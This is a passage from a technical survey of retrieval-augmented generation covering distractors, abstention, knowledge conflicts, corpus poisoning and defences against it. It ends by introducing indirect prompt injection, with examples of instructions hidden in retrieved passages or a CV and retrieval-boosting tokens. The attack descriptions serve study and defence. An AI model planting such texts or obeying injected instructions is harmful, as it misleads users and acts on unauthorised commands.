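| Tuned | Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% |
| Tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| Tuned | Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 98.1% |

With a random passage in its context, the tuned model declined nearly every question, including those it could answer from memory. The base model still answered 89.4% of the easy ones correctly, so instruction tuning probably caused most of the refusals. The other two models lost less accuracy on TriviaQA. Qwen3-Next still answered 48.8% of its easy questions correctly with a distractor and 33.9% with a random passage. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, none of the three tuned models answered more than 4% of the easy questions correctly with either kind of passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024)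 that six models dropped a trained answer in over 60% of cases after an unrelated passage.

Yeh and Li also recorded the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used the state at the last token of the prompt because the model computes the first word of its reply from that state. Random passages moved it furthest from its position with the question alone, and the further it moved, the more often the model declined to answer. In base models, this movement was largely absent. Relevant passages moved the state only a little.

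Yeh and Li conclude that relevant passages mostly confirm what a model already knows and have limited influence on hard questions, but the models' answers don't fit the second claim. Hard questions are those a model got wrong without passages, so accuracy on them started at zero, and relevant passages raised it to 65.2% for the tuned Gemma. A small shift in the hidden state was evidently enough to change the answer. The larger shifts probably reflect whether the model answers or declines more than which answer it gives.

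In Llama 4, the states for random passages separated from the rest by about layer 23. The states for relevant and distracting passages overlapped until about layer 35 and never separated completely. So the model picks out off-topic passages fairly early, but distinguishes less well between passages that contain the answer and passages that only resemble them.

Real contexts usually hold several passages. When Yeh and Li added three distractors to one relevant passage, accuracy on hard questions fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 13.7 points on average. On easy questions the average loss was 5.5 points. Three random passages cost only 2.5 points on hard questions. The paper describes performance as largely preserved and suggests that developers can retrieve more passages without much filtering. That is reasonable advice for easy questions, but the hard ones are where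 a system most needs retrieval. (Each combination had only 41 to 134 hard questions, so the individual figures are rough.)

Some distractors do more harm than others. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used a measure that Amiraz and colleagues had introduced that year. They told a model to answer question $q$ from a single passage $p$ or to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage held no answer. For a passage without the answer, the distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

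$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its distracting effect scores above 0.8. If someone asks when the Aldmoor bridge opened, a passage saying that the bridge reopened in 1958 after repairs might score 0.9, while one on the town's market might score close to 0. With dense retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages, and stronger retrievers returned more distracting passages.

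The measure shows that the model would answer from one of these passages if it had nothing else to go on. It doesn't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that these passages lower accuracy on more than 60% of the questions. When the context also held a relevant passage, one hard distractor lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about 6 or 7 points, from roughly 80%.

### Sufficient context and abstention

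A context can contain many relevant passages and still not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. A context that gives a false date for the bridge is therefore sufficient, while one that gives two dates with no way to choose between them is not.

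Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate whether each question's context was sufficient, and its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. It rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they tested, even though MuSiQue comes with its own passages.

Ideally, a model would answer when it has enough information from the context and its training, and decline otherwise. In Joren and colleagues' tests, adding passages made models decline less. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Differences in design may explain why Yeh and Li found that passages led to refusals. They gave the model a single unhelpful passage for a question it could answer, while Joren and colleagues gave it up to 6,000 tokens, which often contained enough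 information to answer the question. A model should decline less when it has received the answer. Gemini's refusal of every question without passages also suggests that the prompt discouraged answers from memory.

When the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They made fewer mistakes when the passages did contain enough, but when they failed, they still usually answered wrongly rather than declining.

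Models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. They could answer many of them without the context, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Sometimes the context supplied part of the information needed and the model inferred the rest. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this was a video game and Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

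A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system decline when the combined score fell below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions but normally gets a larger share of them right. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, the combination raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10 points on HotpotQA at high thresholds, but didn't help that model on MuSiQue. They also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

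Itai and colleagues tested newer models with an instruction to say so when the passages contained no evidence. The models should have declined to answer 60 of the 114 questions, nearly all because the evidence was missing, and should have answered the other 54. The table gives the English results.

| Model | Correctly declined | Declined although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
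| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 7.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the best score in the first column, but it also declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered. A high score for declining is hard to interpret without the second figure. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores don't suggest that this alone makes a model better at recognising missing evidence, since GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, did as well as GPT-5 and better than o3. One question is worth almost 2 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

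### The order of the passages

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models tend to use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt and overlook the middle. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", and developers began reordering passages so that the best ones came first or last. In the usual test, researchers place one relevant passage at different positions among irrelevant ones.

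Cuconasu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with five passages and then tried real search results. In the controlled test, the relevant passage appeared with four weak distractors, each with a distracting effect below 0.2. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last, next to the question. The passage's position had a small effect in a context this short.

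Position affected distractors in the same way. A hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36% to 44% at either end of the context and 28% to 34% in the middle. Moving the top-ranked passages to the ends therefore helps the model use the relevant ones but also makes the distractors among them more harmful.

With passages from an actual search, the two effects largely cancelled out. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in five ways, including at random and by the positions that had worked best in the controlled test. They tested four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and for each one, no arrangement gave significantly different accuracy from random order. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 75.5%. Accuracy varied most for Qwen, from 68.5% with the best-ranked passage first to 71.7% with the positions chosen from the controlled test.

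Real search results also weaken the effect of order because if three of the five passages contain the answer, some will be in good positions in any order, and if none does, reordering can't help. So a developer who passes on five or ten passages has little to gain from reordering them. These tests used short factual questions and models from 2024, and they don't show what happens when a context holds hundreds of passages. Order can still decide a particular answer even when its average effect is small, especially if two passages contradict each other.

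### False passages against correct knowledge

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested passages that state a wrong answer, whereas the unhelpful passages in the tests described so far only lacked the answer. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, for example by multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 or replacing names with similar or absurd ones. Six models answered each question without a document and then with the different versions of its document.

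The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The third covers the reverse. The first two columns don't add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave neither answer.

| Model | Followed the false document | Kept its own correct answer | Followed the correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
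| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, though the abstract attributes this rate to models in general. Claude Opus followed false documents half as often as GPT-4o and correct ones just as often, so a model can resist errors without ignoring useful corrections.

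Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth, so plausible errors are more dangerous than absurd ones. For example, when asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv" without a document and "Simferopol", the correct city, with the original document. It repeated the error when the city in the document was changed to "Sevastopol", but answered "Simferopol" when the city was changed to "Simpsonsopolis", perhaps because the absurd name was similar enough to bring back the real one.

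The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its prior answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of that answer, the chance that the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the kind of question. Even at the steepest rate, a rise in probability from 0% to 100% would lower that chance by only 45 points.

Wu and colleagues' standard prompt told the model to answer using the retrieved context. When a looser prompt asked it to use its own judgment as well, GPT-4 followed the documents less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did. So in some of the cases these tests count as the model being misled, it was following the prompt's instruction to use the context.

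*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* later found that models followed retrieved text much more often than they had in ClashEval. Four of the five models it tested followed a single conflicting source 97% to 100% of the time when their prior certainty was low and 94% to 99% when it was high. Part of the difference may be that ClashEval included absurd alterations, which models often rejected. *Three Regimes* also describes earlier experiments with conflicting results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another, which can leave a passage incoherent, and models often kept their trained answers. Xie and colleagues wrote fluent false passages, and models followed 96% of them.

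*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments on facts that change over time or are open to dispute. The more changeable a fact was, the less a passage influenced the models, and changeability predicted this better than the fact's popularity did. A RAG system needs the opposite, at least for facts that change over time, because what a model learned about them in training is most likely to be out of date.

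### What makes a passage persuasive

For many questions, the web offers several answers and no simple way to check them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web paragraphs arguing for each side. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model gave the paragraph's answer. For a "yes" paragraph $p$ and a set $N$ of "no" paragraphs,

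$$\mathrm{WR}(p)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model's answer and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders.

The win rate rose with the similarity between the question's and paragraph's embeddings for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

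Models' ratings of how convincing a single paragraph was, from 1 to 5, had little to do with the paragraph's win rate. A developer therefore can't find out which passages sway a model by asking it.

These results are easy to overinterpret. The models tested date from 2023. An older model, Claude Instant, edited the paragraphs, and some of its rewrites may have been worse than the originals. One edit counted as improving relevance added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, and that clarity alone could have helped. The prompt also told the models to use only the information in the text, which discouraged checking it against what they had learned in training. Finally, results from constructed passages may not carry over to real ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites experiments in which an assertive tone made models follow a text more often, but also later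 work that found almost no such relation in real documents.

If models do find a passage more convincing when it closely matches the question, a page that repeats the user's wording would be more likely both to be retrieved and to be believed over a better-supported page beside it. Anyone who plants false passages could exploit this.

### Passages that disagree with one another

Retrieving more passages can make a model less likely to follow a false one, but also less likely to follow a correct one. Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the original one. This reduced how often GPT-4o followed false documents from 58.2% to 38.3%, and correct ones from 90.3% to 86.8%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell less for false documents, from 28.7% to 23.7%, but more for correct ones, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

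Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of contradictions within the context. Some contradictions were explicit, and others appeared only after several steps of reasoning. The models consistently favoured earlier evidence, which the researchers identify as a main obstacle to resolving the conflicts. So the order of passages can matter when they conflict, although it made little difference to overall accuracy in Cuconasu and colleagues' searches. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy and made summaries more balanced by adjusting the models' internal states during answering, without further training.

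Itai and colleagues included only three questions with contradictory evidence, too few to establish how often models notice contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in all three, while many other models relied on one source and didn't compare it with the rest.

Some sources also only appear to disagree. Wan and colleagues found one web page saying that coral snakes live in Africa and Asia as well as the Americas, and another placing them in the southern United States. Neither is wrong, because the first covers both Old World and New World species and the second describes only American ones. The best reply would explain the difference or ask which snakes the user means.

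### When a model should defer

The case for deferring to retrieved passages is that retrieval can correct outdated or missing knowledge only if the model accepts what it reads. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with the correct one. The 2020 model of Lewis and colleagues likewise had to accept its new copy of Wikipedia to name the new world leaders. The same experiments also support the case against deference, since a model that accepts corrections this readily will also accept errors.

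Which consideration weighs more depends on how often the passages are right. Take the conflicts in which either the passage or the model's own answer is right, but not both. Let $s$ be the share of them in which the passage is right, $T$ the rate at which the model follows a correct passage, and $K$ the rate at which it keeps its own correct answer. Its accuracy in these conflicts is

$$A=sT+(1-s)K$$

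ClashEval's overall accuracies, 74.3% for Claude Opus and 61.5% for GPT-4o, are for $s=0.5$. Always following the passage would give an accuracy of $s$, or 50% here. With the values of $T$ and $K$ in the table above, always following it would be more accurate than GPT-4o once $s$ exceeded 77%, and more accurate than Claude Opus once $s$ exceeded 86%. If a company's manuals are right in 95% of such conflicts, a model that always follows them will be more accurate than either. Wu and colleagues point out that their collection has far more errors than ordinary documents, so their rates don't describe everyday use.

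The value of $s$ also varies from question to question. If a passage of this kind is right with probability $\rho$ and the model's memory with probability $\pi$, and their errors are independent, then

$$s=\frac{\rho(1-\pi)}{\rho(1-\pi)+\pi(1-\rho)}$$

The value of $s$ is above one half exactly when $\rho$ is greater than $\pi$. If passages are right 95% of the time, $s$ is 68% for a fact the model gets right 90% of the time, so the model should follow the passage. For a fact it gets right 99% of the time, $s$ is only 16%, and it should keep its own answer. Well-calibrated deference means following a passage when it is more reliable than memory on that question, and reporting a confidence that matches how often the resulting answers are right. If a model changes its answer in 100 conflicts and is 80% confident each time, about 80 of the new answers should be right.

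By this standard, the fault is to follow reliable and unreliable passages equally often, or to ignore both. Following a false passage isn't always a fault, because a model that follows passages it has good reason to trust will sometimes be wrong, just as a careful person who relies on a good encyclopaedia will.

A remedy can also lower accuracy if its designers tune it on a collection with more errors than the one where it is used. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the higher-ranked answer. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% when the document was right in half the cases ($s=0.5$). But it also made GPT-4o keep its own wrong answer in about 17% of the cases where the document was right, up from 4%. If the document were right in 90% of cases ($s=0.9$),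 accuracy would fall from 84.5% to at most 81.5%.

To estimate $\rho$, a model needs information about the source. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates from their paragraphs, and a pipeline that passes on only the text also leaves them out. The model then has to judge a medical regulator's page and a forum post by their wording. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence did not reflect the unreliability of the evidence it received, although irrelevant evidence lowered its confidence on most measures.

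Some tasks require the model to defer completely to the retrieved text, whatever else it knows. If a user asks what notice period a contract sets, the model should give the period in the contract, even if it has learned that the law requires a longer one. It can mention the law separately.

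## Attack experiments: false passages planted in the document store

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants texts in a document store so that a RAG system gives a false answer to a chosen question. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted text for that question and the text then leads the model to the attacker's answer. The planted texts in these experiments only make false claims. Planting instructions for the model to follow is a different attack.

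### Why the two conditions can conflict

To succeed, a planted text must rank high enough to reach the model and must also lead it to the false answer. For example, a copy of the question ranks high but contains no false answer, and a fluent false claim may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested both conditions by planting five texts per question in a system that gave the model five passages ($k=5$). Some of the texts met only one condition. The table shows the share of retrieved passages that were planted, then the share of questions that got the false answer.

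| Planted texts | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| A false claim alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Texts designed for both conditions | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The conflict appeared on Natural Questions and MS MARCO but not on HotpotQA, where a false claim ranked high without further work. HotpotQA questions tend to be long and specific, so a text that answers one probably shares enough of its content to rank high.

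### The PoisonedRAG experiment

The last row shows the result that made PoisonedRAG well known. The stores held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, and the answering model was PaLM 2. With seven other models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 98%. The attacker couldn't read the store, use the answering model or, in this version, use the retriever. The attack also worked on 95% of the Natural Questions targets when the store was a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages.

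The attack was easier than a store of millions of passages suggests, because a text written for one question competes only with the few passages that score high for that question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages the model received were planted, so it usually had no true passage to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues raised $k$ above five, true passages entered the context and the attack's success rate fell.

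The attacker also knew every question in advance and wrote each text for one of them. The test used 100 questions from each collection, all with short factual answers. To check how much the exact wording mattered, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question five times. Success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO, so an attacker needs to anticipate the question but not its exact wording. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a larger loss for a different attack, where 32.3% of successes failed after rephrasing. The most common reason, in 43.5% of these failures, was that the new wording changed what the retriever returned.

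Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that this measure can overstate success. They tested the attack on Llama 3 8B with 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 17 replies even without planted text, in 60 with one planted passage per question, and in 96 with five. But a language model used as a judge classified only 35 of the replies in the one-passage test as endorsing the false answer, and another 9 as uncertain.

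### Competing true passages

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on the same question sets. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions and 81% of HotpotQA questions. When the researchers added more passages with the correct answer to each store, the attack's success rate fell to 11% and 20%.

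On Natural Questions, the retriever's F1 score for planted texts fell from 0.96 to 0.48, where 1 means it returned all of them and nothing else. The false claims in Zou and colleagues' test also scored 0.48, yet they succeeded 69% of the time. The two experiments used different grading methods, but the other passages in the context probably explain much of the gap in success rates. In the enlarged store those passages often contained the correct answer, while in the original store many of them may not have.

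Additional true passages gave less protection against CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with a single planted text. They reduced the success rate of the more effective of its two versions from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 47% on HotpotQA. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than passages with the correct answer.

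If this pattern holds outside the benchmark, well-documented facts are fairly safe from planted passages, but obscure ones are not. Many pages give the capital of France, but a company's store may have only one passage on how to reset a particular valve. Unlike most defences, adding true passages should not lower ordinary accuracy, although someone has to find or write them.

### Filters

A filter removes passages with features that planted texts tend to have, such as high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the text poorly. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity couldn't separate their planted texts from true ones, because a language model had written most of the planted text fluently. A threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts would also remove a large share of true ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, since the planted texts all differed. Checking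 passages for relevance helped only a little. CRAG, a system that does this before answering, still gave the false answer to 78% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, because the planted texts were relevant.

Other filters use the retrieval scores. A single planted passage may score far above the rest, and this gap can reveal it. Dahal and Xiong set such a detector to refuse about 1% of ordinary questions. On HotpotQA it stopped 59 of the 60 false answers caused by one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 caused by five, because all the retrieved passages then scored high and the gap disappeared.

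In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler filter that removes any passage containing a near copy of the question. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 12% or less in every test. Without an attack, the filter lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only slightly, from 49.3% to 49.0% on HotpotQA, from 56.1% to 55.6% on Natural Questions and from 47.7% to 45.1% on MS MARCO.

TrustRAG, another defence they tested, looks for groups of retrieved passages with unusually similar embeddings and removes them. It then has the model compare the remaining passages with what it learned in training. The reason for looking at groups is geometric. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the embeddings of the planted texts, $c$ their average and $q$ the question's embedding. Then

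$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert p_j-q\rVert^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert p_j-c\rVert^2+\lVert c-q\rVert^2$$

The left side measures how far the planted texts are from the question, and the first term on the right measures how spread out they are. The spread can't exceed the distance from the question, so texts that are all very close to the question must also be close to one another. An attacker who spreads the texts out to avoid TrustRAG has to move some of them away from the question, which makes those texts harder to retrieve.

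### CamoDocs

Jung and colleagues built the CamoDocs attack to get past both kinds of filter. Its planted texts don't repeat the question, and they mix false claims with harmless material in a way that makes the texts' embeddings less alike. They planted ten texts for each of 1,000 questions per collection, and the retriever gave the model five passages for each question. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer.

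| Defence | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA: CamoDocs | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions: CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for copies of the question | 7.6% | 75.2% | 7.1% | 40.4% |
| Removal of outlying embeddings | 61.6% | 76.1% | 64.7% | 41.7% |
| Language model as filter | 60.0% | 71.2% | 58.4% | 35.7% |
| Reranker | 61.7% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 47.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.1% | 59.2% | 51.1% | 21.8% |
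| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |

CamoDocs got past the filter for copied questions on both collections. Averaged across the seven defences, it was the stronger attack only on HotpotQA, at 60.8% compared with 43.9% for PoisonedRAG. It averaged 31.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 41.9% for PoisonedRAG, and 24.7% on MS MARCO, compared with 42.9%. The equation points to a possible reason, which is that texts that are more spread out tend to be further from the question. When Jung and colleagues added the question to the CamoDocs texts, the average on Natural Questions rose to 43.4%, but the filter for copied questions then caught most of the texts.

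The attack also worked on newer commercial models, averaging 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But these two tests used only HotpotQA, the collection where CamoDocs did best.

TrustRAG was the most effective defence in the table, but the accuracy lost by using it depends on the questions. The equation applies to true passages too, so several good passages about the same event can look like a planted group. On HotpotQA without an attack, TrustRAG removed 13% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, it removed 91%, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored with no passages. Changing the threshold never raised accuracy on NeoQA above 12.6%.

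Most of this loss does not show up on HotpotQA because the model can answer 37.2% of the questions from memory. A company that uses RAG for its own documents is in a situation more like NeoQA, where the model can't rely on memory.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defences that act during retrieval. In a test on Natural Questions with one retriever, they reduced the success rate of an attack optimised against that retriever from 90% to 2% or less. The paper also reports that they preserve ordinary retrieval.

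### Answering from each passage separately

A different approach limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and then combines the answers. In the simplest version, each passage's answer counts as one vote, and the most common answer is chosen. A planted passage can still produce a false answer, but it can't change the answers produced from the other passages.

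Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about when the Aldmoor bridge opened ($k=10$), and an attacker plants two that give 1958 instead of 1931. The planted passages add two votes for 1958 and push two other passages out of the top ten, which in the worst case removes two votes for 1931. The table shows the votes for 1931, for 1958 and for no answer.

| Votes before the attack | Worst case with two planted passages | Winner |
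|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 0 | 1931 |
| 7, 1, 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 1931 |
| 4, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 1958 |

In general, let the correct answer have $v$ votes before the attack and the most popular false answer $w$. With $m$ planted passages, the correct answer keeps at least $v-m$ votes and no false answer gets more than $w+m$. The correct answer is therefore certain to win if

$$v-w>2m$$

To withstand two planted passages, the correct answer needs a lead of at least five votes. Even if all ten passages support the correct answer, the guarantee no longer holds with five planted passages, because the vote could be tied. This matches the condition Jung and colleagues give for RobustRAG, that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious. PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs both planted enough texts to violate this condition, so the RobustRAG results in the CamoDocs table don't contradict the guarantee.

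Planted passages can succeed even when they are fewer than half of those retrieved, if few true passages contain the answer. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of RobustRAG that has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines keywords from those answers. One of the five passages retrieved for each question was planted. On Natural Questions, the defence reduced endorsed false answers from 42% to 20%. On HotpotQA, the rate was 38% of the questions with a clear verdict, about the same as with no defence. HotpotQA questions depend on linking passages, so probably few of the separate answers are correct even without an attack.

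The same problem lowers ordinary accuracy. When there was no attack, turning on the defence made 17 of 73 correct Natural Questions answers wrong, and 5 of 64 on HotpotQA, counting only questions where the judge could reach a verdict on the defended answer. Dahal and Xiong call these figures preliminary, because the judge was often uncertain and agreed with people less on correctness than on endorsement. Producing separate answers also requires running the model once per passage or group instead of once per question.

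How researchers count success can also change which defence looks better. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG left the number of replies containing the false answer at 60 out of 100. It removed the false answer from 20 replies and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read these replies and found that 14 of the 20 new ones mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. By the judge's count, TrustRAG reduced the number of replies endorsing the false answer from 35 to 11.

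### Weighting by source

A system could also give more weight to passages from trusted sources. Suppose each planted passage in the last row of the voting table came from an unknown website and counted for 0.2 of a vote, while the others counted for 1. In the worst case, 1931 would win by 2 to 1.4. This weighting helps only if the attacker can't write to a trusted source. If both planted passages were on a trusted site, each would count for a full vote and 1958 would win again.

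The drawback of weighting passages by source is that true information from a little-known source also counts for less. If a local newspaper reports that a road has closed and an older government page says it's open, the system may give the outdated answer. None of the seven defences Jung and colleagues tested weights passages by source, so their results don't measure this drawback.

Telling the model to be careful does not replace information about sources. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsed false answers rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The instruction also lost some correct answers when there was no attack (5 of the 70 with a clear verdict on HotpotQA and 13 of 83 on Natural Questions).

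### From success rates to risk

A 90% success rate means the attack works on 90% of the questions the attacker chose, after the attacker has planted the texts. If one in 10,000 user questions is a target, a 90% success rate changes 0.009% of all answers. The attack could still do serious harm if the target is a question about a drug dose or a company's solvency.

The experiments assume that the attacker can write to the store. This is plausible for a store built from public web pages or from a wiki that anyone can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, though it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that planting texts is harder where staff control what enters the store, though an employee could still do it.

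*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the RAG security literature, found that 28.4% of it was about data poisoning and 14.9% about general defence frameworks. These shares reflect what researchers choose to study, so they don't show how often attacks happen either.

Attackers can predict some questions more easily than others. An attacker can guess that people will ask who runs a large company, but can't easily predict a follow-up that depends on earlier turns of a conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks were less effective in such conversations, and much less effective in systems that decide for each question whether to search.

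The number of competing true passages also varies between stores, and an attacker may try to reduce it. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against false claims, does not cover attacks that flood a store with irrelevant documents to push out the relevant ones.

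## Attack experiments: retrieved text that carries instructions

A planted text can also contain instructions for the model. In the Aldmoor bridge example, someone could add an instruction to passage A for any AI system that reads it to recommend a certain hotel. The passage would still give the correct date, so a user who asked when the bridge opened might get the right year followed by an advertisement. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads content containing an instruction from someone with no authority to instruct it. A false claim mostly affects answers about its own subject, but an attacker can use an instruction to request anything the system is able to do, such as sending an email.

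### Why a passage can act as a command

The developer's instruction $\tau$, the user's question $q$ and the passages $C$ reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it computes the probability of each next token $y_t$ of its reply:

$$p_\theta(y_t\mid \tau, q, C, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply written so far. Every earlier token, whoever wrote it, can affect the next one. The calculation has no rule that lets facts in $C$ affect the reply but blocks commands in $C$ from doing so. Developers put markers around the different parts and train the model to give priority to the developer's and user's instructions. The model learns to follow those markers as a tendency, which can fail on text unlike the text it was trained on.

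*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into an SQL database command, the visitor can type something that the database executes. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

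The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes text that the system will later read.

A model can't solve the problem by ignoring every instruction in a passage. The ship manuals that Rossi and colleagues used consist largely of instructions, and the operator wants the system to pass them on. If a user tells an assistant to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, the assistant has to follow some of what the email says. Whether an instruction has authority depends on what the user wants, which the model must infer.

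### Getting the instruction retrieved

Most earlier experiments placed the injected text directly in the context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a retriever would return it at all. The study used 11 collections from BEIR, with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection. A text that contained only the instruction, and so was unrelated to the questions, never reached the top five in any collection.

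Adding about ten tokens that an automated search had tuned to the expected question made the retriever return the text nearly every time on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but with about 15 tokens the retrieval rate typically exceeded 80%. Copying the question into the text was less effective and reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

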